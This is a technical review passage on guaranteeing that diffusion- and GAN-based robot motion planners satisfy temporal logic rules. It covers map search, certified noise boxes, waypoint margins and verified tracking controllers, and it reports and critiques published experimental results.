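Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the planner isn't complete. To remove "or" from a formula, it replaces "always in Kitchen or Hall" with "always in Kitchen, or always in Hall", which rules out plans that move between the two rooms. The search can also miss a solution if a time estimate is poor, and the diffusion model can't produce motions that are too different from its training data.

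They compared their planner with robustness guidance as used in CTG, the traffic model from 2022. Both methods used diffusion models trained on the same maze data, and a simple controller executed the plans. The table shows results for the largest maze, with 150 tasks per row:

| Task | Success in execution, guidance | Success in execution, search and diffusion | Planning time, guidance | Planning time, search and diffusion |
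|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one region and avoid another | 34.7% | 92.0% | 55 s | 3.6 s |
| Reach two regions | 16.7% | 81.3% | 69 s | 2.9 s |
| Visit one region before another | 26.7% | 79.3% | 136 s | 5.6 s |
| Visit four regions in order | no feasible trajectory | 69.3% | – | 7.5 s |

The difference is large, but the test favoured the new planner. Liu and colleagues had no independent way to tell which random tasks were possible, so they kept only the tasks for which their own search found waypoints. They also computed robustness from a subset of the states in each run, which can miss brief violations.

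A second experiment avoided the selection problem for most types of task. It used a simulated robot on an open square with one round obstacle. A solver that knew the robot's exact dynamics confirmed that the tasks were possible. On these tasks, the search found waypoints in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of task, and 69.5% to 96.5% of runs succeeded. Average planning time was at most 2.9 seconds, compared with 3.8 to 151 seconds for the solver.

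### Learned skills and samplers

*Diffusion Meets Options* (Feng, Luan, Ma and Soh, 2024) combines diffusion with options, which are skills that run for several steps until a stopping condition holds. According to Liu and colleagues, the method uses hierarchical reinforcement learning to break a co-safe LTL task into subtasks and a diffusion model to generate trajectories for each. They say it plans more successfully and generalizes better to new tasks. However, unlike an exhaustive search, a learned choice of subtask can't prove that no sequence of skills satisfies the formula.

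The method also favours sets of trajectories whose similarity matrix has a large determinant, which makes the trajectories more varied. For two plans with similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and $s$ elsewhere, so its determinant is $1-s^2$. This is about 0.02 for two nearly identical plans ($s=0.99$) and 0.99 for two very different ones ($s=0.1$). The sampler is therefore less likely to return the same plan many times, and the higher layer has more options.

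Diffusion can also supply the continuous values, such as grasps and arm movements, that task and motion planning must find along with a sequence of actions. *DiMSam* (Fang, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) plans how to use a microwave whose shape and hinge are unknown. A planner called PDDLStream proposes a sequence of actions and uses samplers to find values that meet each action's constraints. One sampler is a diffusion model that generates a push together with the resulting movement of the door. If the samplers fail, the planner draws more samples or searches for a different sequence.

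In one task, the robot had to close a door, but an object was in the way. The planner first proposed pushing the door directly. Every sampled push led to a collision, so the planner switched to moving the object and then pushing the door.

DiMSam's goals describe the final state, such as "the object is inside and the door is closed". The planner works out the order of actions from the conditions that each action requires. To enforce a rule about order, such as "not Passageway until Kitchen", a designer could store the automaton's state as one of the planner's facts and forbid any action that would put the automaton in its *failed* state.

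Fang and colleagues say a sampler should be sound, meaning it generates only values that satisfy its constraint. Training a diffusion model on examples that satisfy the constraint doesn't guarantee this. The collision check and the test for whether the door is open are also neural networks, so the planner can accept a plan that fails.

They compared two ways of sampling pushes. With rejection, the model generated a push from the door's current state and the planner discarded it if the predicted door didn't end up closed. With guidance, the gradient of the "closed" classifier steered the sampler. They ran each task 15 times in simulation:

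| Task | Sampling | Runs with a plan | Share of those plans that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an obstacle and close the door | rejection | 100% | 60% |
| | guidance | 100% | 87% |
| Put an object inside and close the door | rejection | 93% | 71% |
| | guidance | 100% | 100% |
| Open the door fully, put a larger object inside and close it | guidance | 87% | 100% |

Guidance led to better pushes in both comparisons, though 15 runs are too few to measure the difference precisely. Fang and colleagues didn't compare the whole system with a standard task and motion planner, because such planners need a model of the microwave. In a separate test, they used the sampler without further training on a real arm to open and close a microwave.

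### A model checker on the robot

A robot that meets an unexpected obstacle needs a new plan quickly. An earlier system connected a simulated car to SPIN, a model checker. The check took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and exchanging data with the simulator took about 3 seconds.

To avoid this delay, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, wrote a small model checker that runs inside the robot's program. Their wheeled robot has a laser scanner and a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap computer with 1 GB of memory. The robot drives straight until it detects an obstacle. The program then uses the latest scan to build a small model in which the robot can turn left, turn right or drive straight, and searches for a safe sequence of these moves.

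The search reverses the usual purpose of model checking. The program has the checker try to prove that no sequence of actions avoids the obstacles. If that claim is false, the counterexample is a safe sequence, which the robot uses as its plan. In a corner, for example, a robot that looks only one step ahead might turn towards the second wall and go back and forth. The model checker can instead find the turn that leads out.

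Chandler and colleagues report that their method performs significantly better than planning only one step ahead. The method only avoids nearby obstacles; it doesn't steer the robot toward a goal or use diffusion. It assumes that nothing else moves, that the robot turns accurately enough and that the scanner's errors stay within a known bound. But their work shows that a cheap onboard computer can run a model checker in real time if the model covers only the robot's immediate surroundings.

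### When a move on the map fails

Using a map of regions means assuming that the generator can produce a motion for every move on the map and that the motion stays in the regions assumed in the search.

Suppose the search has chosen the route through North, and the generator has to connect (1.2, 0.2) to (2.8, 0.2), which are both in North. If most training trajectories go straight, the generator may return a segment through (2, 0.2), which is inside Passageway. The search recorded *waiting* for the whole segment, but the labels along the generated path put the automaton in *failed*. Triangular regions help because a straight line between two points in the same triangle never leaves it, but a learned generator may still take another path.

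The experiments with diffusion models contain failures of this kind. On the open square, Liu and colleagues tested tasks that required reaching three regions in any order while avoiding a fourth. The search found waypoints for 97.5% of these tasks, but only 69.5% of runs succeeded. In the mazes, most failures came from segments that ran into walls or contained large jumps between consecutive states. Like plan C, a plan with such a jump can still satisfy the formula.

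These failures become more likely as the number of segments grows. In the largest maze, 83.7% of single segments between random points succeeded when there was no formula to satisfy. If each segment succeeded independently at that rate, four in a row would succeed 49% of the time. The measured success rate for visiting four regions in order was higher, at 69.3%, possibly because the search had picked easier segments.

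Feedback from the motion layer can correct an overly optimistic map. An exact check would detect the segment through Passageway, and the planner could draw another segment. After several failures, it could choose South instead, as Bhatia and colleagues' planner would, or divide North into smaller regions. Bhatia and colleagues report that their method doesn't scale to harder problems without this exchange between the layers. Liu and colleagues' planner searches before it generates motion, and it doesn't use failed segments to revise its waypoints. They suggest replanning during execution as future work.

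Feedback works only if the planner detects the failure. In DiMSam's first task, 40% of the plans found with rejection passed all the planner's checks and then failed in the simulator. In some cases, the robot pushed too close to the hinge to move the door. Nothing triggered a search for another plan because the planner's samplers had reported success.

Feedback from generated segments also can't add a route that is missing from the map. If the map shows a usable door as a wall, the search never proposes a route through it. Replanning may also come too late if the planner discovers a violation only during execution. For example, a robot that has entered Passageway before Kitchen can no longer satisfy a rule that requires the opposite order.

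### Search compared with guidance

A search can prove that a rule is impossible to satisfy, which guidance cannot do. The proof holds if the map includes every move the robot could make and no path through it leads to acceptance. Liu and colleagues' search can't give this proof because it tries a limited number of random points and relies on estimated times. When a search finds a path, the generated motion may still break the rule, so this design needs an exact check at the end, as guidance does.

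The search takes very little time for short rules on a flat floor. In the largest maze, when one region had to come before another, Liu and colleagues' planner spent about 5.5 of its 5.6 seconds generating trajectories. But maps become impractical for systems with many dimensions. Dividing each joint's range into ten intervals gives ten million cells for a seven-joint arm. Liu and colleagues avoid this by planning only the position of the arm's hand, but then the search can't check whether the rest of the arm will fit. Guidance needs no cells, but it requires computing gradients during sampling and can get stuck when a rule requires a very different route.

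The search also makes plans less diverse. Suppose 90% of the training trajectories that satisfy the rule pass through South. Rejection sampling would preserve this share, while a shortest-path search that breaks ties in favour of North would always send the robot through North. The diffusion model could then vary the path only within the chosen regions. Keeping several accepting paths would restore some diversity. With a discrete diffusion model trained on sequences of regions, exact sampling with an automaton could also choose routes roughly as often as they occur in the data.

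## Proving that a generator's outputs satisfy a formula

In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues leave the trained generator unchanged and restrict its random input to regions where every plan provably satisfies the formula. This rules out bad plans before they are generated, whereas an exact check catches them only afterwards.

This requires the initial noise to determine the whole plan. An ordinary diffusion sampler adds fresh noise at every denoising step, so Giacomarra and colleagues use a deterministic sampler called DDIM, which works with a model trained in the usual way. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction of the noise in $\tau^i$, each step computes

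$$\tau^{i-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\;\hat\tau^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{i-1}}\;\hat\epsilon.$$

The whole sampler is then a fixed function $G$ that turns an array of noise $z$ into a plan $G(z)$.

A proof for all possible noise would still fail. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deterministic diffusion models with typical architectures can almost always produce any output from some noise, however they were trained. Some noise therefore leads to plan A, which runs straight through Passageway, so a certificate has to exclude that noise.

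### Growing a box of safe noise

The search for safe noise starts at a random point and follows the gradient of the plan's robustness to a point $z^*$ that scores well. Around $z^*$ it places a small box, which contains all noise whose coordinates each differ from those of $z^*$ by at most $\varepsilon=0.01$. A neural network verifier then tries to prove that every point in the box leads to a satisfying plan. If it succeeds, $\varepsilon$ increases by 0.005 and the verifier tries again. The last box with a proof is kept. (The published pseudocode tests the box that has just failed, so it would never keep one, but the text makes the intention clear.)

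The program repeats this from other starting points, for at most 20 non-overlapping boxes with a generative adversarial network (GAN) and five with a diffusion model. The gradient search only finds candidates, so a poor score can waste time but can't invalidate a proof.

### How bounds pass through the network and the formula

Testing many points in a box proves nothing about the points in between. A verifier instead computes bounds that hold for the whole box. As a small example, suppose a generator has one noise input $z$ and always returns plan B, except that the third waypoint is at $(2,y)$ with

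$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(2+z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1+z),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\max(u,0).$$

ReLU is a standard building block of neural networks. For $z$ in the box $-1.2\le z\le 0.8$, the plan obeys "not Passageway until Kitchen" if $y$ stays above 0.5.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each quantity. The first term lies between 0.8 and 2.8 and the second between 0 and 1.8, so $y$ lies between −1 and 2.8. This range includes the centre of Passageway, so the proof fails. The lower bound is loose because it combines the smallest first term with the largest second term, although no single $z$ produces both.

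Linear bounds keep track of $z$. The first term equals $2+z$ throughout the box. The second has a bend at $z=-1$, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that is never below it, $0.9(z+1.2)$. This gives

$$y\;\ge\;(2+z)-0.9(z+1.2)\;=\;0.92+0.1z\;\ge\;0.80.$$

Every possible third waypoint is therefore at least 0.3 outside Passageway, and the box is safe.

In a real network, the verifier does this layer by layer. Multiplying by weights and adding introduce no error, but each bend adds a gap between the upper and lower lines. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a related method that represents each gap by an extra variable. The formula can become a few more layers of the same network, since

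$$\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad \max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

In the example, the lower bound on the rule's robustness is 0.3, which proves that every plan from the box satisfies the rule. Giacomarra and colleagues attach the formula's true-or-false value to the generator and require a lower bound of 1, meaning "true". They compute these bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, using its linear method, CROWN, because intervals were too loose to be useful.

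A proof can fail even when every plan in the box satisfies the formula, because the bounds may be too loose. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a more elaborate verifier, explains the usual remedy, which is to split the box and try again on the smaller parts, where the lines fit more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, but halving the box along each of 34 dimensions gives about 17 billion, so a verifier has to choose its cuts carefully.

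### Why the guarantee holds with probability one

Let $B$ be the union of the certified boxes and $p$ the original distribution of the noise, a standard normal. The certified generator draws from $p$ restricted to $B$, which has density $p(z)/p(B)$ inside $B$ and zero outside. Since every $z$ in $B$ leads to a satisfying plan,

$$\Pr\big(G(z)\models\varphi\big)=\int_B\frac{p(z)}{p(B)}\,dz=1.$$

The proof is short because it relies on the verifier for the difficult part. It also shows that any two points in $B$ keep their original relative likelihood, since both densities are divided by the same number.

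Sampling from the boxes is easy. The coordinates of the noise are independent, so the probability of a box with sides $[l_j,u_j]$ is

$$p(B_i)=\prod_j\big(\Phi(u_j)-\Phi(l_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The sampler picks a box with probability proportional to $p(B_i)$ and draws each coordinate from a normal distribution cut off at the sides of the box. It never has to reject a sample.

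The "probability one" result assumes a network that computes with exact real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a proof about such a network may not hold for the program that runs on a computer. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They built networks whose behaviour depends on such details, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them. An ordinary planner is unlikely to contain a deliberate trap, but an exact trace check on each finished plan would take little compute and would still be a sensible precaution.

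### Results on four tasks

Giacomarra and colleagues tested GANs, which produce a plan in a single pass, and diffusion models. Both learned from trajectories made by a conventional planner. The tasks were:

- U-maze: keep a safe distance from the walls of a U-shaped maze.
- Crossroad: stay on the road and finish in the region for a left turn.
- Obstacles: finish close to a goal without touching any of four obstacles.
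- City: fly a drone without hitting buildings.

The table shows the share of generated plans that satisfied the rule. Each "guided" plan comes from its own gradient search over the noise.

| Task | GAN, original | GAN, guided | GAN, certified | Diffusion, original | Diffusion, guided | Diffusion, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-maze | 8% | 100% | 100% | 26% | 87% | 100% |
| Crossroad | 27% | 72% | 100% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
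| Obstacles | 11% | 96% | 100% | 9% | 56% | 100% |
| City | 47% | 99% | 100% | – | – | – |

In the U-maze and Obstacles tasks, the original generators broke the rule even though none of the training trajectories did. The certified generators never broke it, as the proof requires.

The rules are fairly simple. The method accepts "until", but none of these tasks requires events in a certain order, so the results don't show how well it would handle "not Passageway until Kitchen". The diffusion columns also can't be compared directly with the GAN columns, because the diffusion models had weaker rules (the gradient search otherwise failed to reach positive robustness) and learned from shortened trajectories, with plans of only 15 to 17 steps.

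### The price of a proof

One verification pass took about 2 minutes for a GAN and 120 minutes for a diffusion model. Verifying the diffusion models was possible only because they used six denoising steps, compared with 100 in CTG and 256 in the planner for robot teams. Giacomarra and colleagues couldn't certify a diffusion model for the City task, which has three coordinates per step and needed more denoising steps to produce good plans.

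Growing a single box from $\varepsilon=0.01$ to $\varepsilon=0.1$ in steps of 0.005 takes 19 successful passes, or 38 hours for a diffusion model. Many of these passes are unnecessary because a proof for a large box also covers every smaller box inside it. Doubling $\varepsilon$ until a proof fails and then searching between the last two values would take about nine passes.

Rejection sampling is a strong competitor to certification. Producing 200 satisfying plans took about 15 seconds with rejection sampling from the original diffusion model, 2 seconds with the certified model, and 60 minutes with guidance. Certification therefore saves about 0.065 seconds per plan compared with rejection. The total time saved would equal the 38 hours spent on verification after about 2.1 million plans, all from the same starting position.

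Unlike rejection sampling, a certified generator has a predictable response time, which could matter for a robot that needs a plan by a fixed deadline.

### How little of the noise a box covers

A diffusion model's noise has as many dimensions as its output. For the U-maze, 17 steps with two coordinates each give 34 dimensions. A single coordinate of the noise lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.0797, so a box of half-width 0.1 centred at the origin contains

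$$0.0797^{34}\approx 4\times10^{-38}$$

of the original probability. The table gives the same calculation for other half-widths and dimensions. The last column corresponds to the 512-step plans in LTLDoG's largest maze, counting only two coordinates per step.

| Half-width | 4 dimensions | 34 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $4\times10^{-9}$ | $5\times10^{-72}$ | $10^{-2148}$ |
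| 0.1 | $4\times10^{-5}$ | $4\times10^{-38}$ | $10^{-1125}$ |
| 1 | 22% | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-170}$ |

Giacomarra and colleagues don't report how large their boxes became. To cover even 1% of the noise in 34 dimensions, a box would need a half-width of about 1.5. In the U-maze, 26% of the original diffusion model's plans satisfied the rule, so even five boxes of half-width 0.1 would leave out practically all of the noise that leads to such plans.

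Low coverage doesn't weaken the proof, but it probably makes the plans much less varied. Nearby noise usually leads to similar plans, so a small box is likely to produce slight variations on one plan. The rule for choosing between boxes reduces variety further. In 34 dimensions, a box of half-width 0.11 has about 26 times the volume of one with half-width 0.10. If the noise is equally dense in both, the sampler chooses the larger box 96% of the time. Choosing the boxes with equal probability instead would keep the guarantee but lose the original relative likelihoods.

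The certified generator preserves those likelihoods only inside the boxes. If most satisfying plans pass below Passageway but all the plans in the boxes pass above it, the generator never produces a plan that passes below. Giacomarra and colleagues acknowledge that, with diffusion models, their gradient search kept ending up in the same regions, and that removing the randomness from denoising greatly reduces the variety of samples even before certification.

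### What the likelihood table can show

To test whether the certified plans remain typical of the original model, Giacomarra and colleagues took 200 samples from each method and added up the log-likelihoods of their noise under the original distribution. Higher values, meaning those closer to zero, indicate more likely noise. These are the results for diffusion:

| Samples | U-maze | Crossroad | Obstacles |
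|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −8823.4 | −8524.9 | −7944.6 |
| Original, satisfying only | −8853.7 | −8452.9 | −7885.4 |
| Guided | −8902.3 | −8459.4 | −7685.2 |
| Certified | −9810.5 | −8691.9 | −8515.6 |

The paper's conclusion that certified samples are at least as likely as guided ones holds for the GANs in all four tasks, but not for diffusion, where certified samples are the least likely in every column. In the U-maze, their log-likelihood is about 4.5 lower per sample than with guidance, so the noise behind a typical certified plan is roughly 90 times less likely.

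The table doesn't measure how varied the plans are. A generator that always used $z=0$ would get the best possible score, about −6249 for 200 samples in 34 dimensions, while producing the same plan every time. The scores are also computed from the noise rather than the plans, and a network can map likely noise to a strange plan. Measuring the distances between generated plans would be a better test of variety.

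The table shows that the boxes aren't centred at the origin, which allows a better estimate of coverage. The certified U-maze samples have an average log-likelihood of about −49. Multiplying that density by the volume of a box of half-width 0.1 gives a probability of about $10^{-45}$, far below the value for a box centred at the origin. The original samples' scores suggest that the actual noise had slightly fewer than 34 dimensions, which would change these figures by several powers of ten but not the conclusion.

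### What the certificate covers

Each certificate applies to one starting position, which the generator takes as a second input and the verifier holds fixed. If the robot starts from (0.1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the proof no longer applies. Giacomarra and colleagues name removing this limit as their main goal for future work. A verifier could in principle treat the starting position as a range, as it does the noise, but the bounds would become looser and the certified boxes smaller.

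The proof also covers only the listed time steps, so a jump like plan C's could still pass, and the proof doesn't establish the motion claim.

### Prospects for larger models

No published work up to October 2026 appears to have proved that a diffusion or flow-matching planner of ordinary size satisfies a temporal rule. Exact verification is impractical because, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes, the computation it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. Approximate bounds take less computation, but they loosen with each layer, and a diffusion sampler runs its whole network again at every denoising step. If each step only doubled the width of the bounds, they would be 64 times as wide after six steps and about $10^{30}$ times as wide after 100.

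Measurements on a real robot policy support this. *STEP* (2026) computes a theoretical limit on how strongly a trained diffusion policy can amplify a change in its input, and the limit is finite but large and conservative. A verifier can improve on this global limit by using bounds for a specific small box, but errors still accumulate in the same way.

Activation functions used to be another obstacle to verification. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), earlier verification work with generators assumed piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, while most image generators end in a smooth one such as the sigmoid. Current tools handle many smooth activations, so network size is now the bigger problem.

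The annual competition for neural network verifiers indicates the current limits of verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. These are GANs with only five inputs, four of them noise, and the task covers small ranges of those inputs. The summary of benchmark networks lists no diffusion model. Another benchmark uses transformers, which many diffusion models also use, but its designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one type of normalization because transformers are so hard to verify.

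The number of noise inputs may therefore matter more than the number of parameters. With four noise inputs, 160,000 boxes of half-width 0.1 would cover the region where every input lies between −2 and 2, which contains 83% of the probability. A graphics processor could check that many boxes if the bounds were tight enough. With 34 inputs, covering the same range would take about $10^{44}$ boxes. A planner designed for verification might therefore use a few noise inputs and a single pass, like a GAN, though its plans might be less varied than a diffusion model's.

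A designer who wants to keep a large diffusion model can settle for a statistical guarantee. If 1,000 independent plans all satisfy the formula, the true violation rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Some tools in the competition use conformal prediction, a more refined statistical method. Ladner and colleagues report that it can scale better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Statistical guarantees allow rare violations, so they don't replace the exact check at the end.

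## From a plan that satisfies the formula to the robot's motion

A robot can break a rule while executing a plan that obeys it. LTLDoG's maze tests show how often this happens. Feng and colleagues generated plans that had to avoid three forbidden blocks in the large maze, then had a simulated robot execute them. Each rate comes from ten groups of 100 trials.

| Method | Plans that avoid the blocks | Rollouts, original controller | Rollouts, careful controller |
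|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 9.5% | 11.0% | – |
| SafeDiffuser | 99.4% | 12.3% | 14.2% |
| LTLDoG-S | 99.0% | 73.0% | 90.6% |
| LTLDoG-R | 98.8% | 92.0% | 99.6% |

The original controller moves on to the next waypoint at every time step, even if the robot hasn't reached the previous one. The careful controller checks the distance and moves on only when the robot has arrived. This change recovered most of what LTLDoG-S had lost in execution and everything LTLDoG-R had lost, so poor tracking caused most of their violations. It barely helped SafeDiffuser, which corrects waypoints with barrier functions during sampling. Its plans are probably at fault, since Feng and colleagues describe them as discontinuous.

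However, careful execution lowered the task reward, which doesn't include penalties for entering the blocks. The reward fell from 127.1 to 76.4 for LTLDoG-R and from 97.3 to 36.2 for LTLDoG-S, probably because the robot took longer to reach its goal.

The losses were larger for rules about order. These are the results on formulas that LTLDoG-R had not seen in training:

| Maze | LTLDoG-S, plans | LTLDoG-S, rollouts | LTLDoG-R, plans | LTLDoG-R, rollouts |
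|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 82.7% | 56.6% | 57.7% | 52.1% |
| Medium | 68.4% | 28.7% | 43.3% | 30.6% |
| Large | 66.6% | 24.9% | 57.5% | 39.0% |

LTLDoG-S's plans satisfied the formula more often in every maze, but in the two larger mazes the robot's motion satisfied it more often with LTLDoG-R. In the large maze, at most 37% of the LTLDoG-S plans that satisfied the formula (24.9/66.6) can have led to a motion that also did. Comparing only the plans for that maze would therefore favor the variant that is worse at producing motions that satisfy the formula.

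### Where the violations come from

Some plans include motions that the robot cannot make. For example, a maze formula mentions only the marked regions, so a plan can satisfy it by going through a wall, even when no path around the walls would. The robot then hits the wall and never reaches the region it needs. Sudden jumps and turns too sharp for the robot cause similar problems.

Other plans are feasible, but the robot doesn't follow them closely enough. Suppose the original controller executes plan B, which goes around Passageway, and the robot covers only half the distance to each waypoint before the controller switches to the next. The robot passes through (0.5, 0.5), (1.25, 0.75) and (2.13, 0.88) and ends at (3.06, 0.44), which is 1.03 from the centre of Kitchen. Kitchen's radius is 1, so the robot stops just outside it. The robot has stayed out of Passageway, but it has still broken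 the rule "not Passageway until Kitchen" because the rule also requires it to reach Kitchen.

The robot can also break the rule between two waypoints even if it follows the plan perfectly, as with plan C. Plan E is a more evenly spaced example, with waypoints (0,0), (1.2,0), (2.8,0) and (4,0). The middle two points are each 0.3 outside Passageway and the last is at the centre of Kitchen, so the plan's robustness is +0.3. But the straight line from (1.2,0) to (2.8,0) runs through the centre of Passageway.

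### How much margin a plan needs

A larger margin can rule out violations between waypoints. Let $d$ be the largest distance between neighbouring waypoints. Every point on the line between two of them is within $d/2$ of the nearer one, and robustness changes by at most the distance that points move. If the robot also stays within $e$ of the lines, then

$$\rho(\text{motion})\;\ge\;\rho(\text{waypoints})-\frac d2-e.$$

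For formulas without "next", the motion therefore satisfies the formula if the plan's robustness is greater than $d/2+e$. A time limit needs extra slack, because the nearest waypoint may be half a step earlier or later. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a similar bound on changes in robustness for STL in continuous time.

For plan E, $d$ is 1.6, so even with perfect tracking the plan would need a robustness above 0.8. It has 0.3, so the test rejects it. When the only danger is a disc of radius $r$, a sharper calculation with Pythagoras' theorem shows that a margin of

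$$\sqrt{r^2+\frac{d^2}{4}}-r$$

at each waypoint is enough. For Passageway and a spacing of 1.6, that is about 0.44.

The general test can also reject good plans. Plan B's lines stay well clear of Passageway, but its largest spacing is 1.41, so it would need a robustness above 0.71 to pass, and it scores only 0.5. Adding points along the lines before checking fixes this. With seven extra points on each line, the spacing falls to 0.18 and the score stays at 0.5, which leaves about 0.41 for tracking error. For plan E, one extra point halfway along each line exposes the violation, since one of these points is (2,0).

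A program can also check the lines themselves. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) evaluates STL formulas on whole line segments, using regions that it shrinks or enlarges by a safety margin. Checking only sampled points is a long-standing problem in planning. *Non-uniform Sampled Motion Planning for Continuous-time STL* (2020) notes that common optimization methods for STL guarantee nothing between two sampled time steps.

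Checking only the waypoints can miss a success as well as a violation, because the robot may visit a required region between two of them. In one example from *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), a vehicle has 12 seconds to visit three regions of radius 0.5, and the optimizer uses only seven time points. The method adds variables that accumulate each region's status over continuous time, so a visit counts even if it happens between time points.

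In a smooth plan with hundreds of waypoints, $d$ is small and the extra margin hardly matters, but a single jump makes $d$ large. This fits the SafeDiffuser results, since a controller that reaches both ends of a jump still has to cross whatever lies between them.

### Certifying the controller instead of the generator

The margin rule leaves open how to prove a bound on the tracking error. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) prove such a bound without verifying the generator. Their method, SaGe-MP, treats each generated plan as a fixed list of numbers and verifies a small neural network that steers the robot along the plan.

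This controller takes as input how far the current state is from each of the next few points of the plan, and outputs a control command. In most of the experiments it has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. Nath and colleagues train it by simulating the robot and minimizing the squared distance to the plan, with penalties for exceeding limits on the state or the controls. The same controller works for different plans, including plans from generators not used in its training.

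If $p_k$ is the plan's point at step $k$, $\pi$ the controller, $f$ the model of the robot and $w_k$ the disturbance, the motion follows

$$x_{k+1}=f\big(x_k,\;\pi(p_{k+1}-x_k,\dots,p_{k+N}-x_k),\;w_k\big).$$

SaGe-MP chains 100 copies of this equation into one function. Its inputs are the starting state and all the disturbances, each anywhere in a given box. The auto_LiRPA library, which Giacomarra and colleagues used to certify generators, computes linear upper and lower bounds on the state at every step. The largest and smallest values of these bounds give a box that contains every state the robot can be in at that step. If every box lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the goal region, the motion is safe for every allowed start and disturbance.

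Feedback keeps these boxes small. Suppose the tracking error starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and each disturbance changes it by at most 0.05. If the controller halves the existing error at each step, the new error is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 in size, so it stays within the original range. Without feedback, the error could reach 5.1 after 100 steps.

Treating all the steps as one function also helps keep the bounds tight. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step. After two steps, the true set is the same square. A method that draws a new upright box after each step widens the box by a factor of $\sqrt2$ each time, so it is twice as wide as the true set after two steps. Bounding both steps together avoids this growth.

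The computation needed for verification doesn't depend on the generator's size, because the generator isn't part of the function. Nath and colleagues could therefore use plans from diffusion models, flow-matching models and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model that takes images and text.

### A library of certified plans

Verification is too slow to run each time the robot needs a plan, so SaGe-MP builds a library of verified plans in advance. It samples plans from the generator, discards those that collide, computes the boxes for the rest and keeps each plan whose boxes are all safe. During operation, the generator produces a fresh plan, and the robot instead executes the library plan closest to it, measured by squared distance over all steps.

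This keeps some of the generator's variety. In one test, a diffusion model produced paths both above and below an obstacle, and a library of just two plans was enough to imitate it well. Nath and colleagues also prove a bound on how large the library needs to be when the dynamics contain no randomness. If each draw has probability $p$ of landing close enough to the fresh plan, then

$$C\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

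draws are enough to include such a plan with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For $p=0.05$ and a failure probability of 5%, that is 60 draws. The theorem assumes that the robot could safely follow the fresh plan and all plans close to it. It concerns how closely the robot imitates the generator. The safety guarantee comes from the boxes and doesn't depend on it.

Nath and colleagues first measured how often plans for a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane were safe without the library. Of 126 plans from the diffusion model, 78.5% were safe when the quadcopter executed them without feedback and 94.4% when the controller tracked them. For 108 plans from a flow-matching model, the rates were 68.5% and 81.5%. In another test, plans from a vision-language model were safe in only 16% of 50 trials, even with the controller. The certified plans were safe from every starting state in the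 set, as the proof requires.

They also compared SaGe-MP with other ways of making a learned planner safe:

- When they computed boxes for a neural planner with 756 neurons, the boxes grew without limit, even though the actual trajectories stayed close together.
- A learned barrier function, which overrides the controller when an action looks unsafe, kept only 46.4% of 1,000 rollouts safe. Training had enforced the barrier condition only at sampled states.
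- A million random simulations of one plan for the quadcopter found only seven collisions.

Computing the boxes took about 101 seconds for a wheeled robot, 123 seconds on average for the planar quadcopter and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional quadcopter with 12 state variables. At 123 seconds each, checking 60 plans one after another would take about two hours. Once the boxes were computed, testing them against a new arrangement of obstacles took about 0.12 seconds.

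### When a box touches an obstacle

In the case with seven collisions, the computed boxes overlapped the obstacle. The overlap alone doesn't show that a collision is possible, although Nath and colleagues say that it certifies this. The boxes contain every state the robot can reach and usually some that it can't. Suppose the robot always stays within 0.4 of plan B's lines, but loose bounds give boxes that extend 0.6 from them. The boxes then overlap Passageway, although the robot can never enter it. The right verdict is "not certified". Only an actual violating run, such as one of the seven collisions, proves that the plan is unsafe.

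Splitting the input set tightens the bounds here too. Nath and colleagues divided the starting states into 4 parts for one quadcopter model and 25 for another. If splitting doesn't help, the program can discard the plan and try the next one.

SaGe-MP's proofs cover only reaching a goal while staying in a safe set, but one could use the same boxes to check a rule about order. "Not Passageway until Kitchen" holds if some box lies entirely inside Kitchen and no earlier box touches Passageway. A box that lies only partly inside Kitchen doesn't count as a visit, because the robot may be in the part outside it.

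### What the proof assumes about the robot

The proof applies to the real robot only if the equation for $f$ and the bounds on the disturbances are right. For the planar quadcopter, Nath and colleagues tried a physics-based model and a neural network trained on simulated flights. They allowed disturbances of up to 0.25 with the physics-based model and up to 0.01 with the neural network. The smaller bound may be reasonable for gusts, but for the proof to hold it must also cover the neural network's errors, and nothing in the reported settings establishes that it does.

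Each plan's guarantee holds only if the robot starts near the planned starting position. For the planar quadcopter, the boxes began within 0.15 of that position with the physics model and within 0.05 with the learned model. Covering a large area therefore requires many plans.

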